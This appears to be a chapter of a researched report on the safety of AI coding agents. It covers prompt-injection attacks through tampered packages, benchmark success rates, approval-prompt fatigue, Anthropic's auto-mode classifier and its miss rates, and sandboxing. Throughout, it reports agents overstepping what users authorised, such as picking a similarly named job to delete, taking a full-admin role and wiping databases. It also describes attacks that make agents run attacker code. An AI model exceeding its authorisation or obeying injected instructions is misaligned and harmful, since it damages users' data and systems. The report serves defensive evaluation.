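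The tampered version passed Amazon's checks and stayed public for two days, according to Fortune (2025). The malicious code contained a syntax error and could not run, so it did no reported damage. Amazon told Fortune that the attack affected no customer resources. AWS withdrew the version, replaced the token and told users to update, but did not publish how many people had installed 1.84.0.

The attacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" rather than hurt its customers. A mistake in the attacker's code, not Amazon's review, prevented the damage. If the code had run, the model might still have refused the instruction, as Claude sometimes did in the Nx attack, but that is not a reliable safeguard for a product with access to cloud accounts.

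The victims in both cases had only installed an update from a supplier they had reason to trust. Restricting which websites an agent may read would not have protected them. Both attacks succeeded partly because an automated process had more permissions than its job required. PocketOS's token had the same problem.

### Claude Code and Codex under the same attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the two best-known coding agents in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It had commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack the versions of both products available on 17 July.

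Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see in advance, and ran each 10 times. Each scenario hid an instruction in material the agent would read during its task. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action in real use, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud.

| Product and mode | Models | Attacks that succeeded |
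|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

With 720 attempts per set-up, the two Codex rates correspond to 42 and 137 successful attacks. If the bypass-mode average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts.

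Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks against Codex by about 70%, but the choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of mode. The Claude models with no reviewer resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. This is encouraging for people who use Claude Code in bypass mode, but only with regard to injection, because an agent that resists injected instructions can still delete the wrong folder by mistake.

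Anthropic paid for the evaluation, sells one of the two products and published the results in the post that announced its new default. These are reasons to treat the results with caution, though keeping the scenarios from Anthropic removed one obvious way to bias the outcome.

The attacks were also a fixed set, which Trajectory Labs had tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. This may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage, because attacks tuned to one Claude model might be expected to work best on other Claude models. But nobody adjusted the attacks to the models being tested, as a determined attacker would.

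Both products used a browser tool that Trajectory Labs built, so that differences between the companies' own browser extensions would not affect the comparison. The test therefore did not cover the safeguards built into those extensions, and Anthropic says the figures are best read as a measurement of the underlying model. The gap also varied by type of task, and OpenAI's model did worse when it had to work from screenshots of a browser. OpenAI then released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, which could change the Codex result.

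If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario resemble each other. If each scenario counts as one observation, the limit rises to about 4%, and the right limit is somewhere between the two.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's own tests show that its models have become much better at resisting attacks over several generations. In one test, OpenAI hid known attacks in the results of web searches and function calls (tool requests), and gave higher scores to models that resisted more of them.

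| Model | Search and function calling |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.910 |

On an easier test involving attacks that arrive through connected services, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure resistance to attacks OpenAI already knew about, so some of the rise may come from training against similar ones.

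Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped both tests because recent models were scoring close to the maximum. It instead used GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to invent new attacks. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of hidden-instruction attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so they will probably resist those attacks better than attacks from an unfamiliar source.

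Another of OpenAI's tests asked the agent only to browse a simulated message board, which was filled with messages urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate for normal use. The result is still striking because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.910 on hidden instructions in search results.

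### A shared benchmark and repeated attempts

The best common benchmark comes from the security company Gray Swan, which ran a competition to find attacks that work on leading models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan built the benchmark from the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. Anthropic tested the models on 1,130 attacks that had worked across several targets.

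| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards. It ran the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards, so this difference didn't favour Claude.

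OpenAI later reported results from the same source, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI's was somewhat harder. Even allowing for that, Opus 5 probably resisted attacks better than Astra.

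OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests don't always rank models the same way. Terra resisted more attacks than Sol on OpenAI's search and function-calling test, with a score of 0.946, but was clearly easier to attack on Gray Swan's benchmark. A buyer who looked at only one test could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the number of attempts as well as the test. In Anthropic's run, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. It was presumably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated failures tend to occur in the hard ones.

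Attackers can make many attempts with little effort. Anthropic notes that a single instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, without the attacker picking any victims. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an attack as good as those in the benchmark would succeed about 200 times if 100,000 agents read the page.

### Attackers who adapt

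Gray Swan's contestants could study how a model responded and try again, but the benchmark replays their finished attacks. Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. A model may resist all of them and still be vulnerable to a new one.

When attackers can keep trying, their success rate varies widely with the kind of work the agent is doing. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A low injection rate in coding is therefore weak evidence of how well the same agent will resist attacks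 when it controls a browser.

That weakness has since shrunk. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own safeguards in place. This is a large change in under six months, although the result again comes from the company that makes the model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

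There is less independent evidence on how agents withstand attackers who adapt, and it is less favourable. In late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said compromised Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a hidden instruction from the website. The result is consistent with Trajectory Labs' figure of zero, but it means an agent can resist every hidden instruction in a test and still run an attacker's code.

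Before Rehberger's report, Willison had asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's figures. He accepted that automatic review was better than asking people to approve every step, and said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. But he doubted that any reviewer could recognise every malicious package, and he preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that an attacker could use to do harm.

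## Anthropic's study of approval prompts and their automatic replacement

A permission prompt protects a user only if the user reads it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and about 86% approved it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. A week later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of its subscribers.

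The experiment is strong evidence that approval prompts do little to protect people who click through them, but weaker evidence that auto mode is safe. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, in which the agent describes, before starting a task, how it intends to do it.

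A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand is dangerous. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem. But the comparison suggests that people still object when the agent asks about something they care about.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

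Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic gives a figure of 5% for rules that allow every shell command, and another 43% for rules that allow any code in a language such as Python. The second kind permits nearly as much as the first, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively switched off the prompts for shell commands. If they are percentages of only the users with a rule, about half of those users had done so, or roughly a quarter of all users.

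OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One employee's settings always allowed the agent to start another Codex agent in bypass mode.

Users may create these rules more out of impatience than considered choice. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A "don't ask again" button does that, and the rule it creates can stay in force after the task that prompted it ends.

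Prompts are also hard to judge, even for someone who reads them, because they show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem.

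Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful with its approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

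The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Neither the survey nor Anthropic's usage data can show how many dangerous commands people let through, because nobody knows which approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by planting a command that was known to be dangerous.

### One dangerous command per tester

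Anthropic hired the testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action, on the same commands.

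The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
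| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, the testers and the classifier together would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

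The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic attributes poor manual review to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering similar questions repeatedly. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. Differences between testers may also explain some of the later decline. A tester who clicks quickly through prompts will reach the fiftieth sooner than one who reads them, and Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position.

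### How auto mode decides

Auto mode leaves file reading and most edits in the project unreviewed and sends most other actions to the classifier. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation, the user's own rules come first. A narrow rule that allows `npm test` still works, but while auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command. It also asks the user the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working folder.

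Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives only a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this check and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Only a small share of actions therefore go through the slower, more expensive review.

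The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requested. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans those contents and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

Anthropic designed the system around four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

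- **Overeager behaviour:** The agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- **An honest mistake:** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as when it takes a shared system for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection:** Hidden instructions redirect the agent.
- **A misaligned model:** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

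Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, using examples from its staff's sessions. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar substitution when it could not find the virtual machines its user had named. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked it because the role gave far more access than the user requested.

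Auto mode's rules have become more detailed over time. They now block a forced folder deletion if the command gives the location as a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. The agent can try again with the actual location written out. This is a sensible response to mistakes like the July 2026 deletions, in which a variable pointed to the wrong folder.

In auto mode, the classifier also treats instructions such as "don't push" or Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit as a reason to block actions it would normally allow. But it gets these instructions by rereading the conversation at each check, so they can be lost when Claude Code summarises a long session, as Summer Yue believes happened with OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, because Claude Code stores such rules outside the conversation.

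After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks, but now it skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

### How often the classifier was wrong

When Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, it published its measurements of how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones.

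| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions at Anthropic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the mode usable by reducing the share of harmless actions that are blocked from about one in twelve to one in 250, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic found that in most misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

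The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary users, but it comes from only 52 actions. It corresponds to 9 misses. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a small sample is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives an interval of about 9% to 30%. The March data are therefore consistent with a classifier that misses anywhere from one dangerous action in eleven to nearly one in three.

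The interval accounts only for chance, and the sample has other limits. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample contains no mistakes that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used these actions to adjust the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. On the other hand, the classifier then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now the newer Sonnet 5.

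Even a mode that missed 17% of harmful actions would be much safer than bypass mode. It would cut the hypothetical developer's yearly risk of serious damage from 39% to about 8%, or to between 5% and 14% across the interval. This assumes that every harmful action goes through the classifier and that it catches them at the same rate as the actions in Anthropic's sample.

Auto mode did much worse in a deliberately difficult outside test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear scope or risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because ordinary work contains far fewer such requests. The result is still a good reason to name the exact branch, folder or server in a request, especially when the task involves deleting something.

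In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks used to measure this included some that Anthropic had never seen.

The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of the classifier's usefulness. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto could see the same figure even if the classifier never stopped a dangerous action.

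### Flagged sessions and the new default

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model then scored how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

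Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default in stages. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for protected health data.

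Anthropic's advice became less cautious over the same period. At the March launch, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In August, it recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Whether the results justify the change

The experiment's artificial setting probably does not account for the whole gap between the testers and the classifier. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working with their own files, because a bad command could not harm them. But even if developers stopped such commands four times as often in their own projects, they would catch only about 54% of them, well below the classifier's 89%.

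The 89% figure is less certain, partly because Anthropic does not state how many different dangerous commands it used. If it showed each of ten commands to about a hundred testers, the result would depend mostly on how the classifier judged those ten. Anthropic also designed the commands to be clearly dangerous, whereas the actions that deleted real databases and home directories often looked like routine maintenance.

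The experiment also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but it comes from another version and from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ from other users'.

The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. In May and June, people had to choose auto mode, and those who did may have worked on different projects from those who didn't. For example, someone about to change a production database may have preferred to approve each step, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group.

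The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems had flagged one manual session in 300 but one auto mode session in 100 (invented figures), severe unrequested harm would have occurred in about 0.021% of all manual sessions and 0.024% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to rule this out. The comparison may be biased in the other direction too, because an agent in auto mode can work longer without interruption and so has more chances to do damage in each session.

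Anthropic has a commercial interest in the study's findings because it sells access to agents. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. That interest does not make the study wrong, and the company published auto mode's miss rate along with the favourable results. Willison pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

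Some independent evidence supports the criticism of manual approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and planning a trip. Seven actions went beyond what the day's goals required, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget, and people explicitly approved most of these. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less than either individual approval or automatic review.

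Anthropic's results therefore support auto mode for people who would otherwise approve prompts without reading them carefully or turn them off. The results do not show that auto mode is better than careful review, and Anthropic said in March that switching would arguably be a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt closely. Probably few people can do that for a whole working day, but more may manage it for a handful of important actions. Claude Code lets users keep prompts for particular commands, such as `git push`, while auto mode handles the rest.

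### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex agents normally work inside a sandbox, so the reviewer has much less to check than Claude Code's classifier. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 needed to go beyond it, and Auto-review approved 713 of them.
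- It denied 7. In 4 of those cases, the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user.

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, more than the 97% that Anthropic treats as a sign of inattention in people. Telling a good reviewer from a careless one requires knowing which requests it denies, as well as how many it approves. OpenAI tested this with synthetic examples, and Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run outside code or leak data.

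These results can't show whether Auto-review is better than Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI generated its overeager cases, which may make them easier to recognise than Anthropic's 52 real ones. Trajectory Labs tested both products, but only on prompt injection.

The two reviewers also have access to different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer can read the output of earlier commands and the agent's messages to the user, and look up missing facts without changing anything. It stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still deny it.

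OpenAI reports that its testers found cases where Auto-review approved commands it should not have, and the company does not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees. The agent can also damage a project inside the sandbox with a command that is never reviewed.

### Judging a command by what it does

Both companies' reviewers decide before a command runs, so they have to infer its effects. This can be difficult even when nobody is trying to deceive them. For example, many software projects have a command called `make clean`, which is supposed to delete temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command actually deletes, so it could remove a temporary folder in one project and the source code in another.

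Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose running the command first and judging the result. Their system, Caper, handles each shell command as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected and records what happens.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of the important effects, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the internet and access to saved credentials.
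4. A second model compares these effects with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 tasks in which an agent could cause a specific harm, such as leaking a credential, while working on a development request. YoloFS-Ext contains 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe version with the same request and command, so any reviewer that blocks the safe version has made a mistake.

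| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers tested auto mode using Claude Code's program and rules, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Neither is an Anthropic model, so the auto mode figures don't measure what a Claude Code customer would get. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, where the agent and reviewing model were the same and only the method of reaching a decision differed.

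On YoloFS-Ext, that difference is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 53.1% to 71.5% for auto mode and 3.4% to 13.5% for Caper inside Claude Code. On SABER, they are 12.2% to 18.0% and 7.8% to 12.7%, so they overlap slightly. Caper's developers built YoloFS-Ext around the problem that Caper is meant to solve. Another team created SABER, so it is probably the better guide to how much Caper would help in varied work.

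Observing the effects helped mainly by reducing false alarms. In one variation, a model read the command and the related files and predicted the effects instead. With these predictions, the reviewer prevented about as much harm as it did with the observed effects, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. Users would soon return to bypass mode if a reviewer blocked that much safe work.

Who made the decision also mattered. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. With this system, 35.3% of the 102 YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. The agent undid something in 66 tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

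With Caper, the agent more often declined or stopped to ask before doing harm, but the share of SABER tasks it completed safely fell from 57.4% without any approval system to 48.6%. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks. Each review took about three seconds, and the cost per task rose from $0.006 to $0.019, which is still very little compared with the cost of a developer's time.

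Caper is best suited to detecting damage on the agent's own machine. It could probably have detected an accident like the one in September 2026, when a clean-up script deleted 48,218 files from a live project, if the snapshot had included those files. It can't safely test a request to delete a volume at a hosting company, because restoring a local snapshot doesn't bring back remote data. Caper therefore disconnects the network and reports only that the command tried to connect. For a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, the reviewer would still have to decide without seeing the result.

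## Running an agent without prompts inside a sandbox

A user who turns off permission prompts can still limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox. The agent can then work for hours without asking for approval, and a mistaken command can normally affect only what the user has put in the sandbox. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in a sandbox, and OpenAI sandboxes its own staff's agents. A sandbox takes effort to set up, and each limit it imposes also stops the agent from doing some useful work.

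### The argument over unrestricted access

Simon Willison has argued both for and against turning off permission prompts. In his October 2025 talk, he said that Claude Code feels like a completely different product in bypass mode. The default mode at the time needed his constant attention, but in bypass mode he could leave the agent to work on a difficult problem while he did something else.

Willison described three side projects that the agent finished for him in 48 hours. In one, it got a text-recognition model running on a type of computer that made installation difficult. This took 40 minutes and three further prompts, and he had breakfast in the meantime. In another, it converted a line-counting tool from 2001 to run in a web browser.

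But Willison had run the first project in a fresh container and started the others in Anthropic's cloud. So he got most of the benefit he described by removing the prompts, without giving the agent his own files and credentials. He ended the talk by encouraging the audience to live dangerously, but in a sandbox.

When Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox for Windows. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or turn on Full access. Full access was arguably the sensible option for someone with good backups and no important credentials on the machine.

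Steve Yegge, a veteran software engineer, gave an agent access to his production systems on Google Cloud. Willison (2025) quotes his account that it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network". Yegge enjoys giving agents more and more freedom, but he calls running them without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" and recommends it only to people willing to take the risk.

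Many people who run agents without restrictions have never had a serious accident. But if they keep the same settings while each new model works longer and does more, the risk is no longer the one they originally accepted.

A better argument is that the time saved is worth an occasional loss. Suppose bypass mode saves a developer 250 hours a year and one session in 10,000 does serious damage. A developer who runs 5,000 sessions a year can expect half a serious loss a year on average, so unrestricted access saves time overall if a typical loss takes less than 500 hours to repair. A lost weekend is far below that threshold. But the calculation doesn't cover losses that can't be measured in hours, such as family photographs, and it leaves out the harm to customers who never agreed to the risk.

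It also leaves out the option of a sandbox, which saves most of the same hours. If a sandbox prevents 90% of the losses and takes 20 hours a year in set-up and failed tasks, it is the better choice whenever a loss would amount to more than about 44 hours of work (20 divided by 0.45). These figures are invented, but a developer whose machine holds nothing worth a week's work could reasonably go without a sandbox.

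### Six ways to limit an agent

An automatic reviewer such as auto mode estimates whether a command is dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledges that any such defence will sometimes miss dangerous commands. A sandbox doesn't depend on that estimate, because the operating system blocks any attempt to delete a file outside the permitted folders, regardless of why the model issued the command.

The table compares sandboxes with other limits that users can combine with them. The set-up ratings in the first three rows follow Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

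| Limit | What it stops | Set-up | Work it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Changes outside permitted folders | Minimal to low | Installing software for the whole machine |
| Container: separate files and programs that share the computer's operating-system kernel | Access to folders the user has not attached | Medium | Building iPhone apps; tests that start more containers |
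| Virtual machine, which has its own kernel | The same, with stronger separation | High, or none if a company hosts it | Work that needs the user's own hardware |
| Network allow list | Connections to unlisted addresses | Low at first, but the list needs upkeep | Web research; downloads from new sources |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Actions the task does not need; use of a stolen key after it expires | Depends on the service | Long jobs; steps nobody foresaw |
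| Snapshots | Permanent loss of the files they cover | Low | Very little |

### Operating-system sandboxes

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic calls this reduction safe but published no accident figures, so the 84% is evidence that the sandbox is convenient, not that it prevents harm. The company also did not state how many people or sessions it had measured.

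The sandbox relies on operating system security features, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands and any scripts or programs they start can change files only in the working directory. A clean-up script that avoids `rm`, and so escapes Claude Code's check on that command, still can't delete files elsewhere on the disk.

The sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains. Anthropic considers both the network and file limits necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any key it can read, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

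This sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools and any connected services run outside it, so Anthropic does not consider it sufficient for fully unattended work. Anthropic tells users of bypass mode to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime applies the same operating-system limits to everything Claude Code does.

The runtime is still in beta and needs careful configuration. It starts with no network access and almost no writable folders, so the user has to list the access the agent needs. If the user allows changes to the folders where Claude Code keeps its settings, a sandboxed agent could add a permission rule there that takes effect the next time Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends blocking such changes and checking the writable folders after an unattended run.

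Neither version works directly on Windows, where users need a Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine. Willison points out that on a Mac, both depend on a command that Apple has marked as deprecated since at least 2017. Codex uses it too, so both companies would need a replacement if Apple removed it.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container starts with its own files and programs, and the user chooses which of the computer's folders to attach. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks all connections except those on a list. Developers can copy the example into a project and adjust the list.

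Developers can undo much of this protection for convenience. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, gives the example of tests that need to start their own containers. Developers often allow this by giving the agent's container access to the program that controls all containers on the machine, which in effect gives the agent control of the machine. Alderson describes a similar problem with test databases, whose accounts often have far more rights than they need. On some databases, an administrator account can run programs on the database server, outside the agent's container.

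Alderson recommends disposable virtual machines instead. The agent can start containers inside a virtual machine without gaining control of the host computer. The developer can save a snapshot of a prepared machine and start each session from it, which takes seconds on fast hardware. A virtual machine still can't protect a remote database if the agent's account there has more permissions than it needs.

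Cloud sessions avoid the set-up because the agent runs on a virtual machine owned by Anthropic or another provider. Willison prefers them because the worst outcome is damage to someone else's computer. The agent can still leak source code, and in any sandbox, Claude Code still sends every file it reads to Anthropic or another model provider.

### One mistaken clean-up in three places

Anna, a hypothetical developer, has a Linux laptop whose home directory, `/home/anna`, holds her photographs, a project called `shop`, and a token for the company that hosts the shop's live database. She asks an agent in bypass mode to clean up after some tests, and it writes a script with two mistakes. The script sends the hosting company a request to delete the live database instead of the test copy. It then runs `rm -rf /home/anna` instead of deleting a temporary folder.

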